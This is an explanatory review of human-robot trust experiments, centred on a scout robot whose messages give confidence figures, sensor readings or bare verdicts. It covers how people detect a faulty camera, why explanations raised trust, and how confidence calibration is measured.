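The design of the task would lead one to expect a near tie in decisions. As Wang and colleagues describe, participants given confidence reports could learn to disregard any verdict below, say, 75%, while those given sensor reports could learn to put the gear on whenever the microphone detected danger and the camera did not. In the invented example from earlier, these two rules select the same buildings, because only that conflict lowers the robot's confidence in "safe" to 73%. If the scripted missions worked similarly, both groups received the same warnings in different words.

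The rule for spotting the robot's mistakes is easier to discover from confidence reports, because people need to notice only that the mistakes come with low numbers. With sensor reports, they have to read three sentences at every building and learn which of two conflicting sensors to believe. That could give the confidence report a small advantage in a task like this one, where every mistake has the same cause and a working sensor contradicts the broken one. It would be less useful where the figure often fell for harmless reasons. People followed the perfect robot 87.8% of the time when it gave its confidence and 93.4% when it gave only a verdict. They may have been overriding correct verdicts that came with low figures, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

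### Two later experiments

A later experiment, *Is It My Looks?*, avoids some of the weaknesses of the 2016 comparison, although it had no sensor report. Wang and colleagues recruited 61 students at a US military school, and each student completed eight missions of 15 buildings, with a supposedly new robot every time. Half the robots reported their confidence and half gave only their verdicts, in an order that varied from person to person. Because everyone received both messages, differences between rounds of recruitment could not favour either one. Every robot was wrong about three of its 15 buildings.

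Correct decisions rose from 69% with the bare verdict to 85.1% with the confidence report. That is close to the improvement of 2016, but this time compliance fell, from 89.3% to 78.9%. If the researchers counted correct decisions in the same way, the formula for right and wrong advice reconciles the two results. With the bare verdict, the students followed about 86% of the right advice and practically all of the wrong advice (the formula gives 101%, which rounding in the published figures can explain). With the confidence report, they followed about 90% of the right advice and about a third of the wrong advice.

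When the robot gave only its verdict, the 2016 participants overrode it too readily, while the students obeyed it too readily. The milder penalty in the later version may have contributed to this difference, since an injury took three minutes out of a ten-minute limit instead of sending the team back to the start. With confidence reports, both groups followed at least nine-tenths of the right advice and roughly a third of the wrong advice. Compliance therefore rose in the 2016 experiment and fell in the student one.

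Ning Wang, Michael Barnes, David Pynadath and Susan Hill compared numbers with sensor readings again in a 2018 workshop paper. According to a one-sentence summary published in 2019, people saw the robot as more open and competent when it gave numerical information about its uncertainty, and as more predictable when it described its sensor readings in words. The summary doesn't give group sizes or the size of the differences. It covers people's impressions of the robot, so it can't show which message leads to better decisions. It suggests that people may notice a difference between the messages that the 2016 questionnaires, which asked about ability and understanding, were not well suited to detect. Sensor reports could plausibly make the robot seem more predictable, because a teammate who can see that the camera and the microphone disagree has some idea of when the next wrong verdict is coming.

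## Which message helps people find a faulty sensor?

A sensor report contains the evidence people need to trace a robot's mistakes to its camera, while a confidence report contains no evidence about any particular part. It is less clear how well people use the sensor evidence. Wang and colleagues asked military students which part of a robot needed repair. The students answered worse after confidence reports than after reports that gave only the robot's verdict, but the experiment did not include sensor reports.

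### Noticing a fault, avoiding harm and naming the part

Someone working with a faulty robot needs to notice that something is wrong and avoid harm at the next building. If they have to repair the robot, they also need to identify the broken part. People can do one of these without the others. A participant who puts on protective gear whenever the robot's confidence is below 75% may stay safe without suspecting the camera. In 2016, people given the two-sensor report could suspect the camera but couldn't tell which buildings hid gunmen.

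| Message | Noticing a fault | Avoiding harm at this building | Naming the broken part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | Mostly after a mistake comes to light | Only the robot's past record helps | The kind of danger it missed narrows the search |
| Confidence report | Low figures come too often, or high ones prove wrong | A low figure is a warning | No more help than the bare verdict, in practice |
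| Sensor report | Sensors disagree too often | A disagreement is a warning | People can compare each sensor's reading with what they find inside |

The two messages are about equally useful for noticing a fault and avoiding harm in the earlier invented example. When the microphone picks up suspicious talk and the camera detects nothing, people given sensor reports see the conflict, while people given confidence reports see the robot's confidence drop to 73%.

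Whatever message the robot gives, the type of threat it missed is a clue to which sensor is faulty. If a participant meets a gunman in a building that the robot called safe, the fault is probably in the camera or the microphone, because the chemical sensor can't detect gunmen. To tell which of the two is faulty, the participant has to know what each one reported.

### Counting the camera's misses

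In the example, a working camera misses 10% of gunmen and a dead one misses all of them. Suppose a person starts with a 5% suspicion that the camera is dead, which is odds of 1 to 19. They read that the camera has detected no gunmen, go in and find one. A dead camera is ten times as likely as a working one to miss a gunman, so the odds rise to 10 to 19, or about 34%. A second miss raises the suspicion to 84% and a third to 98%.

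People can reach the same conclusion without this arithmetic by roughly counting the camera's misses. But they need some idea of how often a working camera misses, which the sensor report leaves out. If a working camera missed 30% of gunmen, three misses would raise the probability of a fault to only about 66%.

Buildings without gunmen are almost useless for finding a faulty camera, because a working camera and a dead one will both nearly always report no gunman. But a single report of a gunman rules out a completely dead camera, even if the report is a false alarm.

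Confidence reports don't let people keep a similar count for each sensor. A person who reads "99% confident" and then finds a gunman learns that the robot was badly wrong, but not which sensor reading caused the error. If the camera and microphone were equally accurate when working, a dead camera would produce the same verdicts and confidence figures as a dead microphone, equally often, so no number of missions would be enough to tell which had failed.

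The two sensors in the example differ in accuracy, so the confidence figures depend on which one fails. A dead camera often leads the robot to wrongly declare a building safe with 73% confidence. A dead microphone often leads it to give a correct warning with only 63% confidence. But only someone who knew the robot's observation function could interpret that pattern, and that person could look at the sensor readings instead.

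The robot could also count the misses itself if its model included the camera's condition, which Wang and colleagues proposed as their next step. It would have to learn what its teammate found in each building. It could then report the probability that its camera was broken, which would identify the faulty part. The confidence report in these experiments is weak because it gives one figure for the whole verdict, and a designer could fix that while still using numbers.

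### The students who had to name the broken part

In 2016, Wang and colleagues measured only how well people felt they understood the robot. In *Is It My Looks?*, the experiment with 61 military students, they added a factual question. After each mission, students picked the components that needed repair from a list that included the chemical sensor and the units that process sound and video. Answers scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong.

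The students took part for course credit, in two sessions totalling two hours. Their eight robots covered every combination of message, appearance and response to mistakes. Half the robots looked like machines on wheels and half like dogs, with ears and a nose. Half the robots also acknowledged their wrong verdicts and promised to update their algorithms when the team returned to base. Neither the appearance nor the promise significantly affected how often students named the broken part.

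The message made a significant difference to every measure.

| | Bare verdict | Confidence report |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 69% | 85.1% |
| Compliance | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 2.99 | 5.07 |
| Felt understanding (1 to 7) | 2.75 | 3.65 |
| Score for naming the broken part (0 to 1) | 0.414 | 0.275 |

Each student received each message four times, giving 244 answers per message if nobody skipped the question. The scores therefore correspond to about 101 correct answers after bare verdicts and 67 after confidence reports.

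The students were worse at finding the fault when the robot reported its confidence, but they avoided more harm. By the earlier estimate, they followed nearly all of the wrong verdicts without a confidence figure and about a third with one. Each robot gave three wrong verdicts per mission, so this means roughly three injuries per mission without the figure and one with it. At three minutes each, three injuries would use up nine of the ten minutes allowed.

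Wang and colleagues suggest that students who received a confidence figure may have let it guide their decisions without thinking about where the robot's recommendation came from. Students who received only a verdict had to rely on their experience of the robot, and in doing so tried to work out what was wrong with it. This explanation is plausible because a rule such as "wear the gear when the figure is low" works even for a student who does not know what the fault is.

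The injuries may also explain the result. Students with bare verdicts walked unprotected into about three hidden dangers per mission, and each injury drew their attention to what the robot had missed. Students with confidence reports were wearing gear at most of those buildings. They could presumably still find out that the robot had been wrong, but had less reason to think about it. If so, they learned less because they had fewer injuries, rather than because the confidence figure made them think less. Comparing students with equal numbers of injuries would help separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't do this.

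Students may also have taken the confidence figures as a sign that nothing needed repair. A robot that reports low confidence just before its mistakes can look like a working robot doing a hard task. The wrong answers would show whether students thought this, but the paper reports only the share of correct answers.

The scores are hard to interpret on their own. The paper doesn't give the number of components on the list, so 27.5% could be close to what guessing would achieve. It also refers to the robot's "one faulty sensor" in one place and to faulty audio and video units in another, which leaves it unclear whether a student who named only the camera would have scored. Both problems affect the two messages equally, so they cast more doubt on how well the students did overall than on the difference between the messages.

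The repetition could have hidden part of the difference. The same components were faulty throughout, so a student who identified them once could give the same answer about later robots, whatever message they sent. Students also knew from the second mission on that they would be asked the question. Even so, they named the broken part only about a third of the time.

### Feeling that one understands the robot

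Confidence reports raised felt understanding but lowered tested understanding, so felt understanding can't be used in place of tested understanding to judge which message helps people find a faulty sensor. In the 2016 results, felt understanding of the faulty robot was almost as high after confidence reports as after sensor reports, but this doesn't show that the two groups were equally good at locating the fault. Wang and colleagues were already concerned in 2016 that people felt they understood the robot's decision-making after messages that contained nothing about how it worked.

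The students may have been right to feel that they understood the robot. One of the statements they rated was "I understand the robot's decision-making process", and someone who has learned that the robot's mistakes come with low confidence figures does understand something about its decisions, because they know when to doubt them. The repair question tested a different kind of understanding, which a team also needs if it has to send a robot back with a fault report.

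### The comparison that is missing

*Is It My Looks?* had no sensor-report condition, so the claim that sensor reports are better for diagnosis is still untested, though the argument for it is good. A person who learns to put on gear whenever the microphone picks up hostile talk and the camera shows nothing has begun to believe the microphone over the camera, which is close to diagnosing a faulty camera. An equivalent rule based on confidence figures doesn't involve any sensor.

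But a cautious person could put on gear whenever any sensor detected danger, without deciding which sensor was wrong. The readings might also make people safe enough to stop investigating, as the confidence figures may have done for the students. Counting the camera's misses also requires people to remember what it reported at buildings they have left.

The 2016 experiment may have collected some of the missing evidence. According to Gurney and colleagues, its questionnaire asked people to rate the accuracy of the camera, the microphone and the chemical sensor separately. The researchers averaged these ratings with others into a score for the robot's ability. If people given sensor reports rated the camera far below the microphone, while people given confidence reports rated the two alike, that would be evidence that sensor reports are better for finding the faulty sensor. Missing answers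 would limit the analysis, since the 2023 reanalysis could use only 78 people's ability ratings, compared with 199 people's for the other ratings.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Human-Robot Teams* (Pynadath, Gurney and Wang, 2022) describes a later experiment by the same group, in which the robot's messages named sensor readings. Each participant searched 45 buildings with a robot that learned from its mistakes. According to the summary by Gurney and colleagues, compliance and correct decisions were highest when the robot explained both its decision and what it had learned. The summary doesn't report whether participants could name a faulty part.

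A better test would measure the three abilities separately. To evaluate a training programme on robot navigation and object detection, Balali, Hudspeth and colleagues asked people to predict when a robot would fail, then to give the reason and a possible fix. Researchers could adapt this method to the scout by showing participants a new set of readings or a new confidence figure, asking whether the verdict was likely to be wrong, and then asking which part to replace.

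### When people repair or assist a robot

Outside the scout task, *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021) tested whether explanations help people identify a fault and choose a remedy. Participants watched a simulated robot that was supposed to carry an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter but got stuck. They saw six failures without any explanation, then twelve more with the type of explanation assigned to their group. For each failure, they picked the cause and the solution.

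One group continued without explanations. The others learned either which action had failed ("Robot could not find the object") or both the action and the reason ("because the object is hidden from view"). Half of the explanations also mentioned the last step that had succeeded. Among the 70 people analysed, those given the reason improved more at identifying causes than those told only which action had failed. The explanation with both the reason and the last successful step worked best. It helped with faults people could see in the scene, such as a hidden object, and with internal hardware or software faults.

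This is evidence that ordinary people can use a diagnosis, but the researchers had written the diagnosis into the explanation, so participants did not have to infer it from readings. In a second experiment, with 41 people, a neural network wrote the explanations from the robot's internal data, and people identified causes about as well as with the handwritten ones. The network had learned from failures that the researchers had labelled with their causes. The scout with a silent camera fault has no such label, so it could not tell its teammate that the camera had failed.

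*I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024), from a separate team at the University of Washington, comes closer to testing sensor evidence. In its experiment, 24 people viewed recordings of a home robot failing to put a cup in a sink, and were asked when and why it had failed. People were no more accurate with all the robot's sensor data than with video alone. They did best with selected images and a written account of what the robot had seen, done and planned, although the paper is inconsistent about whether this improved accuracy over video alone or only saved time.

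A designer therefore can't assume that more sensor data will improve diagnosis. The scout's sensor report has one sentence for each sensor, which makes it much closer in length to the written account. But the written account also included an interpretation of the data, which readers of the scout's report have to work out themselves, so the experiment can't show whether brevity alone would have been enough.

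The robot's report also has to include data from the sensor that recorded the problem. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026), a simulated robot arm dropped objects because its grip was weak, the object was heavy or the surface was slippery. A program trained on the arm's force measurements identified the right cause 99% of the time. The best program trained on camera images was right 55% of the time, compared with about 35% for guessing. But when the robot had failed to find an object at all, images were enough for 91% accuracy. A report based on camera images would therefore be a good guide when a robot can't find an object but a poor one when it drops something.

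Pathak and Krishna also tested six small, open AI models that interpret images. From images alone, none diagnosed the dropped objects better than a program that always guessed the most common cause, and their stated confidence didn't indicate when they were right. One model gave a confidence of 50 for every dropped object and another gave 100. When the models received the force measurements as ten lines of text, four of the six did better than the guessing program, getting 46 to 54% of diagnoses right compared with its 40%. A script stood in for the human helper, so the experiment doesn't show how people would use the same ten lines.

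Their calculation of when a robot should ask for help shows how certain a diagnosis needs to be. They count a wrong repair as ten times as bad as a retry, and asking a person who is usually right as three times as bad as a retry. With those weights, the robot should act on its own diagnosis only if it is right more than about 59% of the time. If similar weights applied to replacing the scout's camera, the repair would be justified after two misses (84%) but not after one (34%).

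*LEAF* (2026), a test of AI agents that control robots, restarted each agent after a failed attempt and varied how much information it received about the failure. Claude Opus 5.5 recovered in 43% of cases when it learned only that it had failed, in 53% when it also received a measurement of its error, and in 93% when it learned the physical obstacle as well. Learning the obstacle also raised recovery from 28% to 61% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 29% to 71% for GPT-6 Astra. The measurement was of error rather than confidence, and AI agents may use information differently from people. Still, as in Das and colleagues' study of people, information about the cause helped most.

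Robots can now generate such explanations from their own records. The system in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) correctly explained every failure to locate an object in one set of tests, and about 78% of its suggested recoveries were right. Its developers have not yet tested whether users find it helpful. Such a system can explain a failure that the robot has recorded, but a silent fault goes unrecorded unless something else, such as an automatic check of the robot's assumptions, detects it.

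### Faults that come and go

A camera that works some of the time is harder to identify as faulty than a dead one, because detecting a gunman rules out a dead camera but not an intermittent fault. Suppose a faulty camera fails at random on half of its scans and otherwise works normally. It then misses 55% of gunmen, so each miss multiplies the odds of a fault by 5.5 and each detection halves them. After two misses and one detection, an initial 5% probability of a fault rises to only 44%.

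People may also regain trust too soon in a camera that fails intermittently. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), an online experiment with videos, found that people's ratings of a robot's reliability recovered quickly once it succeeded again, even without an apology or an explanation. That is reasonable after a one-off error, but with an intermittent fault, every success would restore confidence in a part that is still broken. A running record of each sensor's misses would therefore help more than a message about the current building.

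In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people solve puzzles with a robot arm that failed three times. For some people, it failed the same way each time, for example by not closing its gripper. For others, it froze once, misplaced a piece once and failed to grip once. Repeating the same failure lowered trust and perceived intelligence less than varied failures did. People may find it easier to adapt to one recurring fault, but the researchers collected ratings and did not test whether anyone could name the cause.

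The researchers also varied what the robot said about its failures. It either said nothing, said that something might have gone wrong, or named the problem and apologised. People rated the robot higher when it acknowledged the failure, whether or not it named the problem. A vague admission may therefore be enough to improve people's opinion of a robot, while giving them little help in repairing it. When the robot named a bad grip or a misplaced piece, it also corrected the mistake, so the ratings can't isolate the effect of naming the problem.

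### Two broken sensors, or no answers

If the camera and the microphone both fail silently and detect nothing, the scout in the example reports for every building that it is 99% confident there is no gunman. The sensor report is equally reassuring, because both sensors seem to agree. Neither message contains a warning, so people can discover the fault only by finding gunmen the scout missed.

Once they do, the sensor report becomes useful again, because they can count the misses of each sensor separately. A working microphone misses 20% of gunmen, so each miss multiplies the odds that it is dead by five. Three buildings where both sensors missed a gunman would raise a 5% suspicion to 98% for the camera and 87% for the microphone. People given confidence reports would know only that three verdicts at 99% had been wrong. (These sums treat the two faults as independent. If both sensors share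 a cable, the cable may be the broken part, and neither message mentions it.)

In many jobs nobody finds out whether the robot was right, so a sensor report provides only weaker evidence of a fault, from disagreements between sensors. In the example, each time the microphone picks up suspicious talk and the camera detects nothing, the odds of a dead camera rise about 3.4-fold. Three such conflicts raise the probability of a dead camera from 5% to about 68%, compared with 98% after three confirmed misses. The estimate from conflicts assumes that the microphone is working properly, since an oversensitive one would also cause conflicts.

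A long run of buildings in which the camera reports no gunman is another clue that it is faulty. If 30% of buildings hold a gunman, a working camera has less than a 3% chance of reporting none in ten buildings. In a town with few gunmen, though, such a run would be normal.

Someone who can't check the buildings can still test the camera safely by having a colleague stand in front of it with a dummy weapon. If the camera responds to the colleague as it would to a real gunman, each failure to detect the colleague is as informative as a real miss. The sensor report shows the camera's reading directly. With a confidence report, the tester would have to infer that reading from a change in the overall figure.

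## Why did people trust a faulty robot more when it explained itself?

The most likely reason is that the explanations made the faulty robot more useful, because people could tell when to override it. People may also have given the robot some credit for their own good decisions. In the 2016 experiment, the faulty robot made the same mistakes whether or not it explained itself, but people rated its ability about 1.8 points higher on a seven-point scale when it sent a three-sensor report or a confidence report than when it gave only its verdict.

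| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | Bare verdict | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty robot | 4.31 | 4.28 | 6.07 | 6.15 |
| Perfect robot | 6.39 | about 6.7 | 6.57 | 6.18 |

(The two-sensor figure for the perfect robot is an estimate from the published averages for both robots together.)

When robots reported their confidence, people rated one that was wrong about one time in six almost as highly as one that was never wrong. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that this might seem "problematic", because they wanted people to learn when to trust the robot, not just to trust it more.

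### Was the trust misplaced?

In this experiment, the people who trusted the faulty robot more followed less of its bad advice, so the higher trust ratings don't reflect blind obedience. By the earlier estimate, people followed about 57% of its wrong verdicts when it gave only a verdict and 28% when it reported its confidence. In the later experiment with military students, confidence reports raised trust by two points while compliance fell by ten percentage points.

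People who received different messages were also, in effect, rating different robots. A robot that gives some warning of its mistakes is a better scout than one that gives none, even though the two have identical sensors and calculations, so it is reasonable to rate it higher.

It is harder to tell whether 6.15 is too high, because no point on the scale corresponds to being right 83% of the time. Ratings also depend on the questions asked. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), people worked with a decision aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. For the 80% aid, average trust at the end was 74 on a single sliding scale but 54 and 56 on two longer questionnaires. Researchers can compare groups that answered the same questions, but they can't tell from one average whether people trusted too much.

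The high ratings could still be a problem at buildings where the message contains no warning. If the camera misses a gunman and the microphone picks up nothing, both messages are reassuring, and a trusting person may not wear the gear that a warier person would. The 2016 papers don't separate these buildings from those where the sensors disagreed, so they can't show whether this happened.

### Did talk alone raise the ratings?

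The two-sensor report is good evidence that people don't trust a robot more simply because it says more. The report was much longer than the bare verdict and described the robot's readings, yet trust in the faulty robot was 4.28 with the report and 4.31 with the bare verdict. Felt understanding was somewhat higher with the report (4.46 against 3.66), but the difference was not significant.

People trusted the robot that gave the three-sensor report far more, even though that report exposed the camera's errors just as plainly. This makes it less likely that the extra talk raised trust and the camera's visible errors lowered it by the same amount.

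The difference may also come from recruitment, since both low ratings came from the first round of participants and both high ratings came from the second. If the second group were more generous raters, they should also have rated the perfect robot higher, and they did not. But ratings of that robot were already near the top of the scale, so they had little room to rise.

In other settings, statements that don't help people make decisions have raised their trust. The ready-made excuse did this in Dzindolet and colleagues' studies, and even a vague admission of failure raised trust in the puzzle experiment by Tabatabaei and colleagues.

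Both the vague admission and a full explanation raised trust when the robot had misplaced a piece or failed to grip one, but neither made a significant difference when it had frozen for 15 seconds and then carried on. The vague admission included a request that the person make any fixes needed, so it may have been of some practical use in the cases where it raised trust. When the robot froze and recovered, there was nothing to fix.

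*Cognitive Trust in HRI* (Manor, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer example of trust that didn't depend on useful information. In the study, 80 students took turns with a robotic dog to search an outdoor area for cubes, some of which helped to decode a message. The dog was either good or bad at finding the useful cubes. It was also either attentive, following the students during their turns and dancing when they found a useful cube, or unresponsive. Students rated the attentive but incompetent dog about as capable as a competent one. The dog's mistakes only wasted a search, whereas the scout's could end a mission, so the scout's manner may have mattered less.

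An explanation doesn't necessarily raise trust at once. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot that declined to help them immediately. Trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot explained its refusal, but recovered better over time if the robot had explained. The 2016 ratings are averages over three missions, so they can't show whether trust in the scout was high from the start or grew as people learned to use its messages.

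### Knowing when to override the robot

Wang and colleagues proposed in 2016 that people trusted the faulty robot more when its messages helped them decide what to do. If so, trust should be highest among people who can tell the robot's good verdicts from its bad ones, and should depend less on how often they obey it.

In 2017, Wang and colleagues tested this with data from 105 people who had worked with the faulty robot. They correlated each person's trust after a mission with two measures of behaviour during it. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

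| Correlation with trust | Mission 1 | Mission 2 | Mission 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 0.256 | 0.345 | 0.538 |
| Compliance | −0.008 | 0.244 | 0.275 |

Trust was significantly more closely related to correct decisions than to compliance in all three missions. By the third mission, correct decisions accounted for about 29% of the variation in trust (0.538 squared), compared with 8% for compliance.

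The researchers also grouped people by whether they followed the robot's wrong verdict and whether they followed the next correct one. Trust was highest among people who ignored the wrong verdict and then followed the correct one. The other three groups didn't differ significantly in trust.

The people who ignored both of the robot's verdicts also wore protective gear at the building it had wrongly called safe, so they survived its mistake. But they trusted the robot less than people who went back to following it. Surviving the mistake therefore can't be the whole reason for high trust.

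These results don't show that good decisions cause trust. Someone who already distrusts the robot is likely to ignore both verdicts, and people rated their trust only at the end of the mission. Trust also appears to be related to later choices, since people who followed the robot's first verdict in a new mission had reported more trust at the end of the previous one.

The analysis also combined people who had received different messages. The useful messages improved both trust and decisions, so the two would be correlated across the whole sample even if, among people who received the same message, better decision-makers trusted the robot no more than the others did.

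The 2017 paper describes a robot with a faulty camera, but three of its group sizes match those that Wang and colleagues listed for the perfect robot in 2016. The 2016 table probably swapped the two robots. The 2017 results are further evidence of a swap, because they include people's responses to the robot's mistakes, and a perfect robot makes none.

### Credit for people's own good decisions

People might also trust a robot more because their missions went well, even when their own choices were the reason. Gurney and colleagues could test this in their 2023 reanalysis because the missions were scripted, so each version of the robot gave everyone the same advice.

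The researchers used regression to estimate how people's ratings changed with their share of correct decisions, holding fixed their compliance (how often they followed the robot) and the version of the robot. If two people followed the faulty robot equally often, the one who made more correct decisions must have followed more of its right verdicts and fewer of its wrong ones.

Among 199 people from the 2016 experiment, each additional correct decision a person made was associated with a rating of the robot's benevolence about 0.13 points higher. Among 159 people in a second dataset who worked with the robot that learned from its mistakes, the figure was 0.10. The benevolence rating covered statements such as "The robot is concerned about my welfare." A person who decides well may understand the robot's ability better, but the robot is no more concerned about their welfare. The ratings therefore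 seem to depend partly on something other than evidence about the robot. Gurney and colleagues suggest that people's mood may have affected their ratings, or that people may have found it more comfortable to blame the robot than themselves.

In the 2016 data, people who made better decisions also rated the robot's integrity higher, by about 0.08 points per decision. This was not true in the second data set. The integrity scale had only three statements, about the robot's consistency, values and principles.

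The results for ability, the rating that rose sharply in 2016, are much weaker. Only 78 people's answers were complete enough to use, and the relationship between correct decisions and ability ratings was not significant. The estimated difference in rating between getting every decision wrong and getting every one right was 0.12 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2.8 to 3.0. The data are consistent with no effect, but also with one as large as the effect on benevolence. In the second set of data, better decisions went with higher ability ratings, but adding people's behaviour to the model did not significantly improve its predictions (p = 0.079).

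By a rough calculation, this bias could explain about a third of the 1.84-point rise. In both the benevolence result from 2016 and the ability result from the second set of data, going from no correct decisions to all correct ones was associated with a rise of about 3 points. With the faulty robot, the share of correct decisions was 20 percentage points higher when people received confidence reports than when they received bare verdicts. Multiplying 3 points by 0.20 gives a rise of 0.6 points.

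Even that may be too high. The 2016 model has four terms to control for the version of the robot, but distinguishing all eight versions would take seven. The model apparently assumed that each message had the same effect with both robots, although the useful messages raised trust only in the faulty one. It could therefore attribute some of the messages' own effect to people's decisions.

Yang and colleagues found a similar bias in a different task. Their 75 participants chose which of two pictures they thought they had seen before, got advice from a decision aid and then gave a final answer. After each of 40 rounds, they learned whether their final answer was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The same kind of error by the aid lowered trust more when participants followed the bad advice. When they had first picked the right picture and the aid advised the wrong one, trust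 fell by an average of 5.0 points if they switched to the wrong picture and 3.7 if they kept their own answer.

There was no equivalent effect for correct advice. When people had first picked the wrong picture and the aid advised the right one, trust rose by 1.9 points if they took the advice and 1.6 if they didn't, which was not a significant difference. The bias is real but small, at least where little is at stake. By the earlier estimate, people who got confidence reports died about one fewer time than people who got bare verdicts. At 1.3 points per avoided error, that would raise trust by less than 2 points out of 100. A death that restarts the mission probably matters more to people than a wrong answer in a memory test, so the effect in the scout task could be larger.

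### What the trust questionnaire hid

The ability score averages responses to 13 statements, which Gurney and colleagues list in full. Two are about the camera, two about the microphone and two about the chemical sensor. The other seven are about the sensors in general or the robot as a whole.

Suppose someone gives the lowest rating, 1, to both statements about the camera and the highest, 7, to the other 11. Their score is (11 × 7 + 2 × 1) ÷ 13, or 6.08, which is almost exactly the average for the faulty robot with the three-sensor report. A score that looks like excessive trust could therefore come from someone who completely distrusts the robot's broken camera and rightly trusts the rest. Someone who gives every statement a 6, including the two about the camera, would score about the same, and the published averages can't distinguish between these two people.

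People given confidence reports had little reason to single out the camera, yet their average score was just as high. At least in that group, the high score probably reflects a good opinion of the robot as a whole.

One of the 13 statements was "The robot is aware of its own limitations." A robot that reports low confidence before a mistake deserves a better rating on this than one that never expresses doubt. But a single statement can move the average by at most 6 ÷ 13, or about 0.46 points, so people must have changed their ratings on at least four statements to raise it by 1.8 points.

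The statements may also have differed between the two rounds of the 2016 experiment. The 78 people with complete ability ratings probably all came from the second round, which had about 81 people. The robot in the first round didn't report microphone readings, so the researchers may not have asked those participants to rate the microphone. This difference would explain little of the rise in trust, because the person in the example above would still score 5.91 instead of 6.08 without the two microphone statements.

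Other questionnaires measure how trusting a person is before they meet the robot. *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) tested one of these, the Disposition to Trust Inventory. Its 12 statements were originally for research on online shopping and are about people in general, for example "Most people are honest in their dealings with others." In three experiments with the scout, the researchers compared how well the inventory and people's early behaviour predicted later compliance.

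| Experiment | People analysed | Later compliance if they followed the first verdict | Later compliance per extra point on the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 experiment | 198 | 9 percentage points higher | No significant difference |
| Military students | 49 | 4 points higher | No significant difference |
| Robot that learned | 148 | 12 points higher | 5 points lower |

Whether people followed the robot's advice right after its first mistake predicted their later compliance better than the trust questionnaire did. In the third experiment, people who followed that advice complied 19 points more often at the remaining 38 buildings than people who didn't, and people who reported more trust on the questionnaire complied less.

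Early behaviour did not always predict later compliance well. In the 2016 data, the model explained 42% of the variation in later compliance without the first decision and 45% with it. Among the military students, compliance over the whole first mission didn't predict compliance in later missions, when they worked with supposedly new robots.

This comparison gives reason to doubt questionnaires about trust in other people, but it doesn't test people's ratings of the robot's ability, which they gave after working with it. In the 2017 analysis, those ratings were related to people's next decision.

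Researchers can instead ask people to bet money on whether a robot will succeed. In the video experiment in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, 326 people bet $2 of their payment before each video on either the robot's success or a coin toss, and said how confident they were in the bet. Someone who bets on the robot presumably thinks it has at least a 50% chance of succeeding.

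Researchers could ask people in the scout task to bet on each verdict after reading the robot's message. People's choice of protective gear already partly reflects whether they expect the verdict to be right, but it also depends on how much they want to avoid losing a minute or dying. Separate bets would measure that expectation more directly, and researchers could compare the bets with what was in the building.

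## When is a robot's confidence figure accurate?

A robot's confidence figure is accurate when it matches how often the robot is right. Several methods produce nearly accurate figures in conditions like those their designers modelled or recorded beforehand. An undetected fault or an unfamiliar setting can make the same figures badly wrong, and even an accurate figure can be useless.

### Calibration and discrimination

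Calibrated confidence matches the record, so assessments given at 80% turn out right about 80% of the time. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the condition as

P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c, for every c from 0 to 1

where C is the confidence the robot reports and Y is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails.

Discrimination is how well the figure separates right assessments from wrong ones. A robot that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% at every building is perfectly calibrated but doesn't discriminate. Its teammate knows that one assessment in five is wrong but can't tell from the figure which ones.

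The usual measure of poor calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023), in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, compute it by sorting assessments into ten groups by confidence and comparing each group's confidence with its record:

ECE = Σᵢ αᵢ × |Aᵢ − Bᵢ|

Here αᵢ is the share of all assessments that fall in group i, Aᵢ is the group's average confidence, and Bᵢ is the share of the group's assessments that were correct. The table shows the calculation for an invented robot that declares 100 buildings safe.

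| Confidence | Verdicts | Right | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 10 points | 2.0 |
| 80% | 30 | 24 | 80% | 0 points | 0 |
| 95% | 50 | 46 | 92% | 3 points | 1.5 |
| All | 100 | 80 | 80% | | ECE = 3.5 points |

This robot is also right 80% of the time. Its calibration error is 3.5 points, while a robot that always reported 80% would have an error of zero. But a teammate of the first robot who put on protective gear at the 20 buildings marked 60% would be protected from half of its 20 mistakes.

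A common measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right assessment has a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The AUC is 0.74 for the robot in the table and 0.5, or chance level, for the robot whose confidence never varies. The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the confidence, written as a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 for a right assessment and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and the robot in the table scores 0.137, compared with 0.160 for the robot with unvarying confidence.

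A figure can discriminate well and still be badly calibrated. In the earlier example of the scout with a dead camera, the calibration error is about 21 points, but the AUC is 0.85 because most of the wrong verdicts come with the lower figure.

Poor calibration is the easier of the two problems to repair. Given enough past cases with known outcomes, a designer can fit a curve that converts each reported figure into the success rate observed at that figure. Platt scaling, a common method, fits an S-shaped curve. Such a curve normally keeps the figures in the same order, so it can't make them more useful for telling mistakes from successes.

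Calibration also describes a set of cases, so a good average can hide one badly calibrated robot. Suppose 20 robots all report 80% confidence. Nineteen are right 80% of the time, and one, with a broken sensor, is right 40% of the time. Together they are right 78% of the time, so the reported confidence is only 2 points too high for the whole fleet, even though the person working with the broken robot sees a figure that is 40 points too high.

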